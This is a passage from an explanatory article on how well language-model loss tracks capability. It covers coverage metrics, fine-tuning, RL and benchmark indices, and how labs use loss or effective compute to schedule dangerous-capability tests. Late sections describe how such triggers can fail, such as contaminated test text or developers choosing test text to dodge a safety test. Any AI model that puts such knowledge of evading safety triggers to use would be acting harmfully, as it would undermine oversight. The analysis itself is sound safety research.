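The divergence limits how bad coverage can be, because Cov_N can't exceed KL/(ln N − 1) when N is above e. But this limit is very loose for long answers. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a divergence of 1 nat, and N has to be about 60,000 before the formula guarantees that Cov_N is at most 10%. For a 1,000-token answer, N has to be about 7 × 10^43.

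Chen and colleagues prove a better guarantee by analyzing what training does. A model misses an answer in its training data if it makes that answer at least N times less likely than the true distribution does. Its loss on each missed answer is at least ln N nats higher than the true distribution's. With N = 100, a model that misses 100 of 1,000 answers loses at least 460 nats on them. It can gain only a limited amount on the other answers, so it is unlikely to be the model that fits the data best. The guarantee doesn't explicitly depend on answer length because the argument counts missed answers, regardless of how large each miss is.

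The difference is clearest for rare answers. If an answer that occurs once in 1,000 cases is missing from the training data, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it zero probability, so its divergence is infinite. But its Cov_N is only 0.1%, because it misses only that answer.

The proof assumes that the model family can represent the true distribution and that training finds the best fit, and neither is certain in practice. For a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues show that with ordinary gradient descent, coverage can get worse as answers get longer, and that rescaling the training steps removes this problem.

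They tested the effect of length by training small transformers to find paths through graphs. The model reads a list of links between numbered nodes arranged in layers, then writes a path from a start node to an end node. In 5% of the graphs, half the layers had two usable nodes, and a rule too complicated for the model to learn determined the right one. The graphs had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. By the end of training, the divergence had grown in proportion to the number of layers, while Cov_16 was about the same for all three sizes.

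A model that only guesses on the difficult graphs has a 1 in 16 chance of finding the right path with 8 layers and a 1 in 4,096 chance with 24. Both count as failures at N = 16, so the difficult graphs add about 5% to Cov_16 at every length. The divergence, however, grows with each extra choice.

### When divergence improves and coverage gets worse

The two measures conflicted in a second experiment. Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained a transformer on three kinds of graph, then fine-tuned it on two of those kinds. The right path followed one rule in 90% of the fine-tuning graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but working this out was too hard for the model.

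The divergence fell throughout the 50,000 steps of fine-tuning, but coverage first improved and then got worse. The table shows why this can happen, using an idealized model that has learned both rules but can't determine which one applies.

| | Equal probability for both rules | 90% for the common rule |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Cov_4 | 0% | 10% |
| Success with 1 sample | 50% | 82% |
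| Success with 4 samples | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| Success with 8 samples | 99.6% | 95.7% |

Matching the 90 to 10 split minimizes the divergence and helps when the model gives a single answer. But it makes the right path rare on the less common graphs, so equal probabilities work better with eight samples.

In the experiment, divergence and coverage predicted pass@4 about equally well across checkpoints, but coverage predicted pass@8 and pass@12 better. Chen and colleagues show this in plots and don't report correlations. "Large N" here means about 12, and they designed the task so that fitting one kind of graph would make the model fit the other worse. The experiment shows that a lower loss can go with worse coverage, but not that this is common when developers train large models on ordinary text.

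### Measuring coverage from losses

Like the reducible loss, Cov_N depends on the true probability of a human answer, which nobody knows. One exception is distillation, where a model learns from another model whose probabilities are available. For other cases, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints. For each checkpoint and opponent, they count the human answers that the checkpoint makes at least N times less likely than the opponent does. A checkpoint's score is its highest count against any opponent, and the checkpoint with the lowest score wins.

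In the idealized example with N = 4, the model with equal probabilities gives the common rule's path a probability of 0.5, compared with its opponent's 0.9, so it is never four times worse. The opponent gives the rare rule's path 0.1, compared with 0.5, so it is five times worse on 10% of the graphs. The model with equal probabilities therefore wins, although its divergence is higher. In the graph experiment, the tournament also picked checkpoints with better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest divergence.

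The tournament requires only each model's total loss on the same complete answers, so it takes about as much compute as measuring the loss. It could compare models with different tokenizers, because it uses the probabilities of whole texts. However, it only ranks models against each other. An answer that every candidate misses doesn't count against any of them, so a model can score well without being able to solve the task.

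### Higher loss, better results after fine-tuning

Coverage concerns what people can get by sampling from a finished model, but developers also train models further. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, the study in which some models with a lower loss did worse on downstream tasks, uses "plasticity" to mean how well a pretrained model learns from further training. Its clearest case is OLMo-2 with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens, or 140 per parameter. The researchers fine-tuned each version for three passes on each of six sets of worked solutions, covering mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension and other subjects.

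| Weight decay | Pretraining loss | Mean accuracy on five benchmarks before fine-tuning | Mean result on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual setting) | 2.609 | 61% | Lowest of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% | Highest |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% | In between |

The 0.098-nat difference between the top and bottom rows is large. The refitted law in *Chinchilla Scaling* predicts that training a model of this size on only a quarter of the data would raise its loss by about that much, although that law comes from other text and another tokenizer. Benchmark scores from before fine-tuning would have led to the same wrong choice as the loss. A weighted loss fitted to base-model scores on those benchmarks would probably have done no better.

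The researchers suggest possible reasons for the greater plasticity. With more weight decay, linear probes identified the topic and sentiment of a text more accurately, and the gap between the loss on new text and the loss on training text shrank. These are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown which change, if any, causes the improvement.

This group also contained only four models, and the one with the usual setting came from an earlier project. The researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given solutions, on models with up to about 4 billion parameters. Within most groups, a lower loss still tended to go with better results. The researchers also say that a much lower loss may outweigh the benefit of plasticity for very large models trained for much longer.

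Longer pretraining may make fine-tuning less effective. Developers often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run. The extra training usually keeps lowering the loss. But *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a study of robot control, reports that Springer and others (2025) found that prolonged pretraining can worsen a language model's results after fine-tuning. In Sagawa and Kojima's chemical models, the results after fine-tuning also stopped improving while the loss continued to fall.

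Over-training doesn't always do harm, though. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on chess games and found that, for every model size they tested, checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher after fine-tuning. Whether extra pretraining helps seems to depend on how far it goes and on the rest of the training setup. A developer couldn't tell from the loss alone when extra pretraining had started to do harm.

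### Predicting results after reinforcement learning

Many current models go through reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Shen and colleagues studied whether pretraining loss predicts performance after this stage. They chose chess because they could train many models with little compute and check every move.

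They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. Next, they fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations of a game before choosing a move, as a form of reasoning. Finally, they used RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using four model sizes from 20 to 680 million parameters. Within the range they studied, scores followed

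score = f(pretraining loss) + g(size, tokens) · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here C is the compute spent on RL and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at the reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. For instance, if f is 50% and g is seven percentage points, a run with a tenth of the reference compute should score 43%.

Pretraining loss predicted scores after a lot of RL better than scores before any RL. Its rank correlation with the score at the reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, was −0.93 for a C_ref of 10^16 FLOP and −0.99 for 10^20 FLOP. The gain per tenfold increase in compute was larger for models pretrained on more tokens (correlation 0.84).

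The correlation of −0.99 calls for caution because Shen and colleagues read the scores off a line fitted to each run. For runs that used much less than 10^20 FLOP, the score is an extrapolation. The line is also an approximation that holds only until scores level off, so the researchers restricted this analysis to puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

A similar test in mathematics used 14 checkpoints from a single run of a billion-parameter language model, taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Each was fine-tuned on worked solutions and then trained with RL. Lower loss again went with better results, but within a single run, almost anything that improves during training would have predicted them.

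As in the experiments of Du and colleagues, the total loss predicts performance very well when the data stay the same. But the chess models trained only on chess, and 70% of the other model's text was mathematical, so in both cases the total loss was close to a domain loss. These findings are therefore not evidence that loss on general web text predicts results after RL. The weight-decay study shows that changing weight decay can also break the relationship between loss and later performance, at least for supervised fine-tuning.

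### Why scores before RL can mislead

Developers who choose the model that scores highest just before RL may not end up with the best model after it. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compared five ways of preparing a model with data that contained no written reasoning. Before RL, one of the resulting models had an accuracy of 27.5%, while the other four scored between 45.9% and 48.8%. After RL, the model that had scored 27.5% reached 61.1%, the highest of the five.

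A model's chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts (pass@k) seems to be a better guide to its performance after RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints and found that a higher pass@k before RL generally went with a higher pass@k afterwards. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites a comparison by Kang and others (2025) in which high scores after supervised fine-tuning sometimes went with worse results after RL, while pass@k with large k and loss on held-out examples were much better predictors. Loss can therefore still be useful at this stage, though the loss in that comparison was measured after fine-tuning rather than during pretraining.

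Coverage may explain this, because RL can only reinforce successes that occur. Suppose a model solves the problems in a training set once in 100,000 attempts. If it makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, there is an 85% chance that every attempt fails, leaving RL nothing to reinforce. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would have about 160 successes to learn from, although both models would probably score close to zero on a small test.

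Qu tested a related idea on three small language models, using artificial tasks that combine several simple skills. Some checkpoints could carry out every skill reliably but didn't improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations of skills, they occasionally succeeded, and RL then improved them greatly. A loss component covering only the separate skills could have been very low in the checkpoints that didn't improve.

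Pass@k can also mislead because, as Qu points out, a model can reach the right answer by luck if there are few possible answers. On a question with four options, random guessing has a pass@16 of 99%. Researchers therefore have to check whether the reasoning is valid in a sample of the successes.

### What RL does to probabilities

RL can raise a model's success rate while its answer loss gets worse. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Lowering the temperature wouldn't have the same effect, because the changes varied too much between positions.

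Consider an invented model with one easy and one hard puzzle.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of solving the easy puzzle | 40% | 90% |
| Probability of solving the hard puzzle | 4% | 0.4% |
| Mean success with one attempt | 22% | 45% |
| Mean of −ln(probability) | 2.07 | 2.81 |
| Mean success with 16 attempts | 74% | 53% |

A person who uses the model's first answer would prefer the model after RL. But the higher loss correctly reflects that the hard puzzle is now harder to solve by repeated sampling. In the chess experiments, pass@1 kept improving with RL, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model and sometimes fell slightly. Which model is more capable therefore depends on how many attempts the user can make and check.

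### Loss for models that reason and use tools

Loss on human text is even harder to interpret for a model that reasons at length before it answers. People rarely write down the ideas they try and abandon, so ordinary text contains little of what such a model produces. RL also rewards the model for reaching the right result, whether or not a person would have written the same steps. As the model's writing becomes less like human text, its loss on that text can rise even while it gets better at the task. Cao and colleagues found the same effect from instruction tuning, before any RL.

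Measuring the answer loss directly after the question doesn't solve the problem, because the model hasn't had a chance to reason. The relevant probability is an average over the reasoning traces r that the model might write:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(r | question) · p(answer | question, r)

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 5% without reasoning first. If it reasons, 80% of its traces lead to a probability of 95% and the rest to 2%. The average probability is then 76.4%, so the answer loss falls from 3.00 to 0.27 nats. One has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, because averaging the losses of the separate traces would give the unsuccessful ones too much weight and result in 0.82 nats.

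Shen and colleagues estimated this average from 128 traces per puzzle. Chen and colleagues suggest a matching version of coverage based only on the final answer, so that a model isn't penalized for reasoning differently from a person. Both approaches need many samples when success is rare. If only one trace in 1,000 leads to the right answer, there is an 88% chance that none of the 128 traces will, and the estimated loss will usually be much too high.

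Tool use creates another difficulty because some of the text comes from outside the model. When a model calls a search engine, the loss on the results measures how well it can predict them, a skill it doesn't need. Shen and colleagues faced a similar problem with the opponent's moves in chess and left them out of the fine-tuning loss. One could likewise take a record of someone using tools successfully and measure the loss only on the commands. But many sequences of commands can solve the same task, and a model that tends to use a different one would have a high loss. If a program can check the result, sampling complete attempts avoids this problem, and −ln(success rate) is then a loss for the whole task. This loss is infinite when no attempt succeeds, so it can't measure progress on tasks that the model never solves in the sampled attempts.

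## Loss as a forecast, a target and a safety trigger in practice

OpenAI forecast both the ordinary loss and a whole-task loss of this kind for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Developers have since used loss to judge new models and to decide when to test them for dangerous capabilities.

### Two forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both forecasts. The company measured the ordinary loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted a power law with an offset to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, it accurately predicted the final loss without using any partial results from the run.

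The other forecast was for HumanEval, the set of programming tasks. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

average of −ln(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. Like average answer loss, this average does not determine the benchmark score.

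OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training ended. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI doesn't explain this, but the formula may be partly responsible. Like the basic formula of Krajewski and colleagues, it has no offset to account for failures that never disappear. Any such failures would be easiest to see on problems that the model otherwise solves.

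The formula also works only for problems that every model used in the fit solves at least once. It therefore can't forecast capabilities that the smaller models lack, which are the ones a developer worried about new hazards would most want to predict.

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

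### Loss on private code

OpenAI still relied on its internal code when it developed GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among the model's developers, quotes one of them calling this code the best held-out text they have. It also records a joke that a model "is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single repository that holds a company's code. The developers explained that private text matters because, if test text is too similar to the training data, a change that only helps the model memorize will seem to make it smarter.

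The published evidence only partly supports the joke. Huang and colleagues found that loss on code closely tracked programming scores across models from different developers but predicted knowledge poorly. Loss on internal code is best understood as loss on one domain, measured on unusually clean text.

Even this text may become contaminated if AI models write a growing share of a company's code, because later models could predict it better simply from having trained on similar output. This is conjecture, but developers could check it by measuring the loss separately on code that people wrote.

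### Effective compute

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) gave loss a possible role in deciding when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The policy defined a series of safety levels, with stricter protections for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic committed to testing a model for the next level's capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even during a training run. Effective compute was defined as roughly the compute that training the model would have taken without any improvements in training techniques. Anthropic proposed measuring it by tracking how capabilities scale, for example through cross-entropy loss on a test set.

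The loss would only have determined when to test whether the model had reached the next level. The tests included fine-tuning the model.

The policy contains no formula for effective compute, but one follows from a scaling law. Suppose an older training recipe has the loss E + k · C^(−a). The effective compute of a new model is the amount with which the older recipe would reach the same loss. If one model has a loss of L₁ and its successor has L₂, effective compute has grown by a factor of

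K = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/a)

With the exponent of 0.155 that Gundlach and colleagues used, a fourfold increase reduces the reducible loss by 19%.

Anthropic also set a safety margin by aiming for tests that give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that just avoids a warning at one test could have four times the effective compute of the warning point by the next. It would then still need 1.5 times as much to reach the dangerous level.

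The margin is sensitive to small errors. In the table, the new model's measured loss is 0.01 nats too high, so the fourfold increase appears later than it really happens.

| Reducible loss at the last test | Drop in loss that counts as a fourfold increase | True increase when the test takes place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 nats | 0.058 nats | 5.3-fold |
| 0.10 nats | 0.019 nats | 9.4-fold |

With a reducible loss of 0.10 nats, the model would already be past the dangerous level. This kind of error is plausible midway through training, when the learning rate is still high and the loss has not had its final drop. Anthropic noted that performance may not scale linearly with compute during training, and committed to fine-tuning unfinished models before testing them.

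### What the trigger has to get right

Using loss to schedule tests requires less than using it as a safety threshold, because developers don't have to know the loss at which a model becomes dangerous. It still requires that the model's dangerous capabilities don't grow too much between tests.

A change in training data could break this requirement. Two models can have the same average loss even though one predicts mathematics much better, and the same could be true of virology or software vulnerabilities. Effective compute would then show no increase, so it would not trigger a test. An ability could also appear suddenly within a single fourfold step. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on a similar policy, warns that planning is most likely to fail when such discontinuous changes happen.

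Another gap is improvement after pretraining, which Anthropic's first policy addressed by also requiring tests every three months. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the interval at six months, and the company explained that it used calendar time because it had no metric for these improvements. The policy required no further testing until either the fourfold increase or the six months had been reached, although the official in charge could order it sooner.

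GPT-5 shows why raw compute isn't a good substitute. It took less training compute than GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*), so a rule that counted only arithmetic operations would not have required new tests. Effective compute is supposed to correct for better methods, but if it is calculated from pretraining loss, it won't include whatever a model gains from later reinforcement learning.

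### How the policies changed

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy defined effective compute by performance on relevant tasks and no longer named loss as the example. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted combination of datasets related to the dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science. It called this an open research question and said it might replace the metric. If Anthropic measures loss on these datasets, the result is a weighted component of the kind discussed earlier.

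Combining the datasets into a weighted loss could hide an important change in one of them. Suppose code has a weight of 0.8 and biology 0.2. If the loss on code rises from 1.00 to 1.02 and the loss on biology falls from 2.00 to 1.90, the weighted loss falls only from 1.200 to 1.196. Tracking each dataset separately would reveal the improvement in biology.

The same version used effective compute more directly in one case. If a model required stricter security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train another model of comparable or greater capability, which it defined as having at least as much effective compute. It would pause training if a model reached that level. Whether training stops depends on effective compute itself, so the measure has to rank the two models correctly.

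*Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes OpenAI's plan to run evaluations as often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI never defined effective compute, so the framework provides no evidence that it used loss to trigger evaluations. If effective compute already includes better algorithms, it is puzzling that the framework lists breakthroughs separately. OpenAI recognized that capabilities in different areas may improve at different rates, and it applied its commitments when any one category of risk increased.

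Later policies rely less on such numbers. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes risk reports every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, but no fourfold rule defines that phrase. The policy still uses a similar idea in an example of what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed. If a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold increase.

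OpenAI now has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that fall under the EU's AI Act. The company explains in it that, unlike its Preparedness Framework, this document depends on legal compute thresholds.

### When the measure becomes a target

Test material can enter the training data by accident. OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training set and excluded the benchmark from its results. It also deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of GSM8K's training set. It ran each exam again without the questions that appeared in the training data and reported the lower of the two scores.

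These documented cases involve benchmark material in training data, but leaked text would also distort a loss. Suppose a model memorizes 3% of a test text and its loss on that part drops to almost zero. Its mean loss would fall from 2.00 nats to 1.94. With a floor of 1.70 and the exponent used above, that drop would look like a 4.2-fold increase in effective compute.

A safety team would then run a test earlier than necessary, which does little harm. It would be more dangerous if the older model had memorized the text and the new one had not, because the team would then miss a real fourfold increase.

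Using a component of the loss to guide training can produce real improvements. Thrush and colleagues used this approach to select websites, and Fang and colleagues used it to give some tokens more weight. Both groups checked their results on tasks as well as on the loss they had used.

Without such a check, researchers can miss a problem caused by a change in the training objective, or see one that isn't there. In the story-writing experiment by Guo and colleagues, a new training objective was enough to make the mean loss conflict with the ratings, even though nobody was trying to manipulate the measure.

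Other risks are still conjecture. The researchers who proposed a loss that penalizes confidence have not tested it. A developer who wanted to avoid a safety test could choose test text on which its models improve slowly, or leave out the subjects that matter most. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* raises the general worry that companies will treat safety requirements as boxes to tick. The documented manipulation discussed earlier involved a public leaderboard, not a loss-based trigger.

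### Indices built from benchmarks

A smooth measure of capability can come from benchmark scores instead of the loss. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) combined the scores of many public models using principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Within a family of models, it rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

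The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also reduces many benchmarks to one number per model. *Epoch AI*, a page in a set of notes by an outside reader, traces its method to item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring tests. In a common form of the theory, a model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · (θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The method estimates all of these together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided that enough other models link those tests.

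Easy benchmarks are poor at distinguishing between strong models. With a = 1, models of ability 4 and 5 score 98.2% and 99.3% on a benchmark of difficulty d = 0, but 50% and 73% on one of difficulty d = 4.

This problem affected Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) uses an internal version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of the outside notes, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the new model, which made its score less certain. The internal scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's public ones, because too few results link the two sets.

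Anthropic used the index to look for a sudden acceleration in progress. It fitted one line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. *Overview*, from the same notes, gives a ratio of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the scores. The policy's criterion of doubled progress corresponds roughly to a ratio of 2, so whether the model passes that threshold could depend on the split.

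| | Loss or a component of it | Benchmark index |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | OpenAI extrapolated loss over a factor of 10,000 in compute | Models must already do better than chance on some benchmarks, and new benchmarks must replace those that become too easy |
| Comparability | Requires the same text and preferably the same tokenizer; a change of training data can shift its relationship with capability | Works across developers if enough test results overlap |
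| Access for outsiders | Requires the model's token probabilities, and OpenAI's best test text is private | Requires only published scores, unless the developer adds private benchmarks |

Outsiders have used this access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and finds that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the ECI to argue that Anthropic had made many months of normal progress in two. Neither analysis could have used a private measure like OpenAI's code loss.

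An index still has the faults of its benchmarks, including leaked questions and selective reporting. Kearns found that the main factor behind benchmark scores is often a stand-in for model size, and the same concern applies to an index. A high overall score therefore doesn't show which dangerous capability has improved, although a specialized index like the one for cybersecurity can help.

Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's everyday experience with Mythos Preview, rather than on its index, to judge whether the model could automate AI research. According to a passage from the system card that andsoitis shared on a discussion site, the company concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Staff experience suggested that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic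 acknowledged that the basis for this judgement is hard to explain to others, because the model does so well on tasks defined precisely enough to serve as formal tests.
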